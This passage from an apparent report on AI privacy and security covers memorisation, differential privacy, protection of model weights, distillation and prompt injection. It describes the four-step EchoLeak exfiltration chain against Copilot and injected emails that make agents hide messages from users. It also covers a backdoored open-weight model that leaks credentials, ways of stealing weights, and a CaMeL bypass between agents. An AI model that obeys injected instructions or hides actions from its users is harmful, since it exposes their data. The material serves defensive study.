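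This is good evidence against treating every correct email address as a leak, but it does not show that today's commercial models do not leak personal data. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. The study also covered only contact details. The forum post contains a town, an employer and a drug, and a model could disclose that combination without repeating a sentence of the post. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that a model's tendency to repeat text exactly does not necessarily predict what someone can learn by asking it ordinary questions. A test for copied text could therefore miss a model that will say, when asked, which employee of a certain firm takes antipsychotics. Models can also infer personal characteristics from context, even if the text contains no name.

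Fine-tuning on private files is riskier than training on the open web. Hospitals and employers now fine-tune models on patients' records or job applications, and *TRAP* cites studies in which such models leaked personal information at higher rates. Some organisations try to avoid the problem with federated training, in which each one keeps its data and shares only its updated weights, but those weights still contain the memorised details.

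### Tests of membership inference

In strong membership inference, an attacker trains many "reference" models, some with the record in question and some without it, and measures how well each group predicts that record. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles. This would be prohibitively expensive for a large commercial model, so most researchers had used weaker methods, which often did no better than chance.

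Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test whether the weak methods were to blame. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a random record from the training set higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

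When the target models were trained on each record once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is better than guessing (0.5) but not very reliable. Repetition strengthened the attack, raising the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797 when one model went through its training data ten times.

The attack was right about 713 of the 1,000 records it most confidently placed in one model's training set. The researchers could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer who tests only for extraction could therefore miss records that membership inference would reveal.

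Like the averages for books, these averages can hide large differences between individual cases. *TRAP* describes a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could tell almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used in training. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. An unusual scan probably has more influence on the model because few others resemble it, so patients with the rarest conditions may be the easiest to detect.

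### Differential privacy

A developer who tests a model can show only that certain attacks failed. Differential privacy, the mathematical limit on one record's influence, holds against all attacks, including those nobody has thought of. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

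Suppose *D* contains the woman's post, *D′* does not, and *S* is the set of models that can complete the post from its first line. If training without her post would produce such a model once in 1,000 runs, then with ε = 2 and δ ignored, training with it would produce one at most 7.4 times in 1,000, because e² is about 7.4. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and at zero her post would make no difference. The term δ (delta) allows a small exception to the limit, and developers set it to a tiny value.

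Private training changes how the software uses each example. Normally it calculates a gradient, a list of the adjustments that would make the model better at predicting that example, and averages the gradients of many examples before changing the weights. Private training adds three steps:

1. It clips each gradient. If the gradient *g* is longer than a limit *C*, the software multiplies it by C ÷ ‖g‖. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, so no example can have more than a fixed influence.
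2. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise is large enough to obscure whether any one example contributed.
3. It counts the privacy spent. Every update reveals a little about the data, and an accounting method adds up these small losses to give ε and δ for the whole run.

Clipping reduces how much a model learns from unusual examples, and noise makes all learning less precise. Developers can offset the noise by averaging over very large batches, but this takes more computing power.

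The guarantee also limits what an attacker can learn about membership. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer used the woman's post. The odds are 1 to 99. Ignoring δ, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2 they become 7.39 to 99:

7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 99) ≈ 0.07

The attacker's belief can rise from 1% to about 7%, whatever the attack. But if the same post appears three times, each copy counts as a separate record and the limits multiply. The odds can then grow by e² × e² × e² = e⁶, or about 403:

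403 ÷ (403 + 99) ≈ 0.80

The bound is now about 80%. An actual attack might perform far worse, but the guarantee no longer rules out one that reaches this bound. Carlini and colleagues likewise write that differential privacy is ineffective at preventing memorisation of highly duplicated data.

### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They did not follow earlier work that applied private training only during fine-tuning, because by then a model may already have memorised personal details from the web, and calling it "private" would give people a false sense of security.

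The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or person. A short post fits inside one sequence, but a patient who wrote on the forum for years would have her words spread over many. Google's sampling also repeated some documents, usually fewer than three times but at most seven, and the guarantee treats the repeats as separate sequences. With seven copies and δ ignored, the bound in the example above exceeds 99.9%, which gives her almost no protection. To protect people, a developer would need to remove duplicates and group each person's writing together, which is hard with anonymous web pages.

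Sinha and colleagues tested the model on about a million passages from its training data, using a 50-token prompt for each, and found no memorisation, even allowing for small differences in wording. All of Google's ordinary Gemma models showed some memorisation. Longer prompts might have revealed more, as they did with *Beloved*, but the mathematical guarantee does not depend on prompt length.

This came with a large loss of ability. The first three rows of the table come from *VaultGemma*. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and show the average FactScore, the share of claims in a model's writing that a reference source supports.

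| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary training) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the Gemma 2 design, which is older than Gemma 3's. But a sharp fall in general knowledge is expected, because private training limits the influence of each sequence and so suppresses an obscure fact found on one web page as well as a patient's secret found on another.

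That loss can also affect physical safety. A hospital that chose a private model to protect former patients' data might give current patients less accurate advice. The FactScore results do not cover medicine, but they suggest the hospital should test the model's accuracy before choosing it.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Much in European law depends on whether a model contains personal data. AI companies have generally denied that their models do. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement to the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", only numbers. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB held instead that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case.

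Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

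The developer has to provide the evidence. The EDPB suggests records of how the developer chose and cleaned its data, any use of differential privacy, and the results of tests against known attacks, including extraction and membership inference. The EDPB does not set a maximum ε for differential privacy or a passing threshold for any test.

This approach depends on what people can get out of the model, so it avoids the argument over whether numbers can be a "copy". Under it, a model could count as anonymous even if it has memorised something. Cooper and colleagues found that, for some books, passages that Llama 3.1 70B would generate with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could still show memorisation, because comparable unseen text had even lower probabilities. Nobody could extract such a passage by asking repeatedly, so the researchers now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text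 that a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce.

The evidence on fine-tuning makes the test harder to pass. A developer who checks only the finished chatbot may find no personal data, while a customer who can fine-tune the model could recover much more. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because users can remove any protection the developer added. Averages also make it hard to judge whether a risk is "insignificant". An attack that barely beats chance overall but identifies a few patients with near certainty poses a significant risk to those patients, so a regulator should ask for the worst results as well as the mean.

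If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to its weights, and a company needs a legal ground to keep or share them. If it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation as long as that involves no other personal data, even if the developer collected the training data unlawfully. This gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity and regulators a reason to demand strict proof. Oddly, the opinion could let a developer who used the woman's post unlawfully escape some of the consequences by showing that the model did not retain it.

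### Memorised information that is dangerous

When a stranger reads the woman's post in a chatbot's answer, the disclosure is a direct harm, and it can also be an enabling failure. If the model tells a man who has threatened her the names of her employer and town, he may be able to find her. A memorised password harms nobody by itself, but an intruder could use it to get into the computers of a hospital or a power company.

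Information about weapons, such as a dangerous laboratory method, may also remain in a chatbot's weights after a developer trains it to refuse questions on the subject. Liu and colleagues found that later training hid memorised books without removing them, and the same weakness in refusals was the starting point for O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological weapons. The experiments on books show that a refusal is poor evidence that the information has gone, but not that models memorise dangerous methods in usable detail.

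Personal data and dangerous knowledge need different defences. Differential privacy protects information that appears in only one or a few records. A model trained with it could still learn a dangerous method that many papers describe, because no single record is responsible for that knowledge. Filtering the data before training suits that problem better. Conversely, a model with no knowledge of weapons could still reproduce a patient's history. A company that wants to prevent both harms has to test for each separately.

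## Protecting model weights

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its chatbot can limit the damage by training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, closing the accounts of people who misuse it or, as a last resort, switching it off. These measures work only while the company controls every copy of the weights.

### What a thief gains

The company's filters and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but the thief can remove it by fine-tuning. The company cannot see what the thief asks the model or get the copy back. After someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, Meta had no way to delete the copies on other people's computers.

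Stealing a model is also much cheaper than building one. The American research organisation RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief needs suitable computers and must work out the model's architecture (its structure before training), but RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

If a model could help a small team make a biological weapon, preventing a catastrophe depends partly on keeping its weights confidential, whether or not they contain personal data. Even if the developer has shown that the public chatbot reliably refuses to help, a stolen copy might not. Theft could also make relations between countries more dangerous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a state that stole a rival's weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race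 between them.

Stealing a model's weights matters less if anyone can already download an equally capable model. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file doesn't stop people from getting it elsewhere.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing passwords, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The remaining four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human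 intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company that encrypts everything could still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. For example, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80%. These figures are rough, since most experts commented on a minority of the methods and they disagreed much more about states than about amateurs. Many national security experts said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known attacks would understate the danger.

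RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
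| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for storage, eight layers |

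RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developing the missing measures might take about five years. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or impractical.

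RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) makes the middle of the scale more concrete. It sets out 262 controls against 31 methods of attack, and RAND's researchers think a company could introduce the controls within six to twelve months.

### What developers have promised

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic describes more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers.

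ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 has to withstand, for example, a senior researcher who turns against the company. Anthropic amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of ASL-3, according to its published version history. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". This is a large exception, since RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

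Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, such as one that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it says safety would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plans include researching unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

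Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties security levels to dangerous abilities. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it recommends level 2 for models that reach a first threshold of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and level 4 for models that could automate machine-learning research. It adds that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". For models capable of harmful manipulation, it recommends level 2, partly because the harm would develop slowly and stronger security would hold back innovation.

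The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach its "High" threshold of dangerous capability. It describes this standard in general terms, such as layered defences and controlled access, which makes it hard to compare with RAND's security levels.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat SL4 as something the industry has to adopt together. The argument makes sense when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief who fails at one company can steal from another. It is much weaker for a company whose model is well ahead, because a thief couldn't get an equally capable model anywhere else.

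Outsiders have little evidence about whether companies keep these promises, partly because describing their defences in detail would help attackers. An evaluation of written frameworks cannot establish whether companies follow them. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that nobody had stated this publicly. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports, and these reviews would be better evidence if the experts could examine the security controls directly.

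### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes weight security a legal duty for some developers. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Act does not define "adequate", but the voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Each company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code's measures include encryption, independent security reviews, and a register of the devices and places that hold the weights. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

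Each company sets its own goal, so two companies could both follow the code while preparing for very different attackers. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption follows the same reasoning as RAND's, but it should not apply to a model that has memorised personal data. Stealing such a model would add little to the risk of catastrophe but could still expose the people in its training data.

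### Limiting how fast data can leave

The large size of the weights offers a defence that few other secrets have. RAND notes that leading models take up terabytes of storage, so a company can make them slow to steal by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits a second, it would leave in:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

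At 1 megabit a second, it would take:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

An intruder could finish the first transfer over a weekend, when few staff are watching. The second would give the company three months to notice. But the same limit does almost nothing to protect privacy, because a one-megabyte patient record could be copied out in eight seconds.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound data transfers with ASL-3. Its security systems can detect unusual traffic and block the transfer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes further and calls for hardware that enforces a maximum transfer speed, which would hold even if nobody detected the theft.

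The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output it has to send out. A text chatbot may meet that condition. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about a thousand people receiving 30 tokens a second each. A service with millions of users needs far more capacity, and one that produces video needs more still. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool that places little burden on legitimate users, while others said they were ineffective and very disruptive.

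Attackers can also compress the weights to steal them faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who controls a server and sends the weights out hidden in answers to fake accounts. If the intruder could compress a terabyte of weights to a tenth of its size, the theft would take about nine days instead of 93. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

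Limiting network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or a thief from finding another copy outside the protected network. It also doesn't protect the methods used to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Protecting them at the highest levels could mean restricting researchers' travel and whom they talk to, which would seriously harm a field that has depended on open exchange.

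### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Limiting network traffic cannot prevent a rival from distilling a model, because the model's owner sells the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's figures for each company: over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's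 campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns partly by their repetitive prompts, which focused on a few abilities. One network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary ones to avoid notice.

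OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The advisory also said that DeepSeek had used distillation to train its R1 and V3 models.

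DeepSeek had already denied part of this. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which might include text written by other companies' AI. Their reply addressed OpenAI's older complaint, not Anthropic's account of what happened on Anthropic's service.

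Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's claims, which rely on IP addresses, account data and reports from unnamed industry partners. The company also has an interest in the matter, since it has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Developers that trained their models on other people's books and forum posts are in a weak position to complain when others train on their output, although using fraudulent accounts is a separate wrong.

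Anthropic argues that illicit distillation is a safety risk because the distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a rival that collects only Claude's answers about programming learns nothing about when Claude refuses. But the rival could add its own safeguards, so distillation is an enabling failure only if the copied abilities are dangerous and the rival leaves them unprotected. Measures to prevent distillation, like other checks on customers, can conflict with privacy.

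### The case for publishing weights

Many companies think model weights should not be secret by default. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports their argument that such models make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. In support of open-weight models, it also describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to help investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face did so because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

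Open weights can also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' symptoms to an AI company or trust how that company handles its logs. But the hospital then has to provide the protections the company would have supplied. Microsoft and NVIDIA gave this warning in a joint paper in October, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

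Keeping a model's weights secret can hide its defects from the people they affect. Cooper and colleagues could calculate how likely Llama was to reproduce each passage of a book because Meta had published the weights. When Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial chatbots, they could count only the text they extracted. If a closed model has memorized a patient's record, the patient has to rely on the developer, or on a few outsiders with limited access, to discover it.

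However, developers of open-weight models often keep their training data secret, and a hidden fault can be very hard to find even with access to the weights. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared in a programming tool that used the altered model, the model disclosed the project's login credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file is the one the developer published, but not whether the original was sound.

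Supporters and critics of open weights can agree about many models. A small model that adds nothing to what criminals can already do is a good candidate for release. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can never withdraw them once they are public. This matters more for a model that could help make a biological weapon, and it favours keeping such a model closed until outsiders have tested it.

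### Letting evaluators in

Outsiders can do many of those tests without receiving a copy of the weights. At SL3, a company's own staff already work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and the company can offer evaluators something similar. To test for memorisation, an evaluator could submit the openings of a thousand passages from the training data and receive the probability that the model would complete each one, so only a thousand numbers would leave the protected network. To find out whether fine-tuning restores dangerous knowledge, she could supply the training examples, have the company fine-tune the model on its own computers, and then question the altered model.

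*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss too much. It recommends that they also be able to examine the model's internal workings, fine-tune it and see documents about its development. To keep the weights safe, it suggests legal agreements, visits to secure sites, and tools that give auditors access while the model stays on the developer's computers.

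These arrangements leave the developer with a lot of control. It chooses the evaluators, may restrict what they publish, and could give them a different version of the model from the one it sells. A regulator could reduce the first two problems by choosing the evaluators and protecting their right to report. The developer could address the third by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights and letting an inspector compare it with the weights on its commercial servers. Even so, a few approved evaluators will try fewer ideas than the thousands of researchers who can download an open model.

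## Attacks and leaks in deployed systems

A company can keep its model's weights secure and still run an assistant that leaks its customers' confidential information. People connect assistants to their email, calendars and files, and sometimes to devices in their homes. An outsider may trick such an assistant into passing on what it can read. The assistant may also leak information on its own, for example by including a confidential remark in a summary sent to the whole office.

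### Prompt injection

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request, and any fetched email, web page or file as a single stream of tokens. Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more authority than the rest, but nothing in the stream enforces this difference, so a model can still follow an instruction written in an email.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The user may type the malicious instructions (direct injection), or an outsider may hide them in material that the assistant will read for someone else (indirect injection). In a similar attack on databases, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, but programmers can prevent this by accepting only input in a fixed format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language is too flexible for that remedy.

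An attacker can steal information this way only if the assistant reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send data out. A hospital secretary's assistant may well meet all three conditions, because strangers can email her, her mailbox is full of letters about patients, and the assistant can write replies. The hospital could prevent the theft by removing any one condition, but each is also a reason for having the assistant.

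### EchoLeak

The route out can be much less obvious than an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and it can read whatever emails and files its user can. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract that material by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack in four steps:

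1. The attacker phrased the email as an ordinary business request to a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed it. The email also told Copilot not to mention it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about her work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the hidden instructions, it wrote sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer.
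3. Microsoft removed most outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. The attacker made the address point to an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically.
4. The software would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, so it passed the secret to the attacker's server.

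The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May 2025, so customers didn't need to do anything. Both made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping such links and images from incoming messages and, reportedly, adding an option to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. The option deals with the cause more directly, but an employee who turns it on can no longer ask Copilot what a supplier wrote.

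Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a commercial AI system, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product. That flaw, discovered in February 2024, also let an emailed injection collect information from a user's inbox, though the user had to click a link. EchoLeak needed no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question.

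### How often injections succeed

Microsoft could close each gap in the EchoLeak chain, but attackers can look for others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to find such gaps, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

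An attack usually succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Unlike a stranger, the attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that have only one turn to work, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

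Developers test newer models on attacks collected from these competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 of these attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 and competing models.

| Source of the figures | Model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Chance that at least one succeeds |
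|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quoted by Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, quoted by Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, quoted by Schneier on Security | Muse Spark (Meta) | 15 | 16.5% |
| Anthropic, quoted by Schneier on Security | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

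The two companies' results are not comparable because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one set and 27.0% in the other, so readers can't tell from the table how much safer Opus 5 is than Astra. Within each set, the newest model did much better than its predecessor. Some developers publish less. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents from spring 2026 and found no injection test from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

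Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports on a test in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards on, the figure for 200 attacks was still 57.1%.

An attacker can also attack many people once each. If a criminal emailed 10,000 users and the attack worked on 0.2% of them, 20 would lose data. Real rates might be lower, because most criminals are less skilled than the competitors, or higher, because a determined attacker can design new attacks for a particular product.

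The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. This is an improvement, but the result covers only the attacks tried. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

### CaMeL

Training and filters make injections less likely to work. Developers can also design the software around the model so that certain injections cannot work, even if the model would obey them. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) describes it as treating language models as untrusted components inside a secure framework.

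CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the emails or files, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before any tool acts on it.

Suppose the hospital secretary asks her assistant to summarise Tuesday's meeting notes and email the summary to a particular doctor. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the doctor. An instruction hidden in the notes could distort the summary, but it could not add a second recipient, because the program was complete before either model saw the notes.

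If the secretary asks the assistant to send the summary to "whoever is named in the notes", an attacker who can edit the notes can choose the recipient without changing the program. The security rules could stop this by forbidding the assistant to send patients' data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, delegates work to specialised agents, using five language models and 949 attacked tasks for each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when every agent used it. The benefit was largest for GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute partly to the limited range of attacks in the test.

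CaMeL lowered the agents' average success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The privileged model has to plan without seeing the data, so it cannot adjust when a file has an unexpected format. *Kairos* (2026) cites a report that CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

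The few attacks that still worked exploited the boundary between agents. In a demonstration, the researchers asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The orchestrator got the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a messaging agent. An instruction hidden in the database was passed along with the summary. The first two agents had handled the instruction as untrusted data, but the messaging agent received it as part of a request from the orchestrator, which it treated as its user. The messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

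Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. No attack then succeeded in their tests, but the agents' success on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

They ran CaMeL without any optional security rules, so their figures mainly measure how well it protects the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its ability to complete ordinary tasks collapsed. The rules-off result probably differs so much from the 0.2% figure because of the kind of attack, since protecting the plan does little to stop an attacker who only needs to alter the data.

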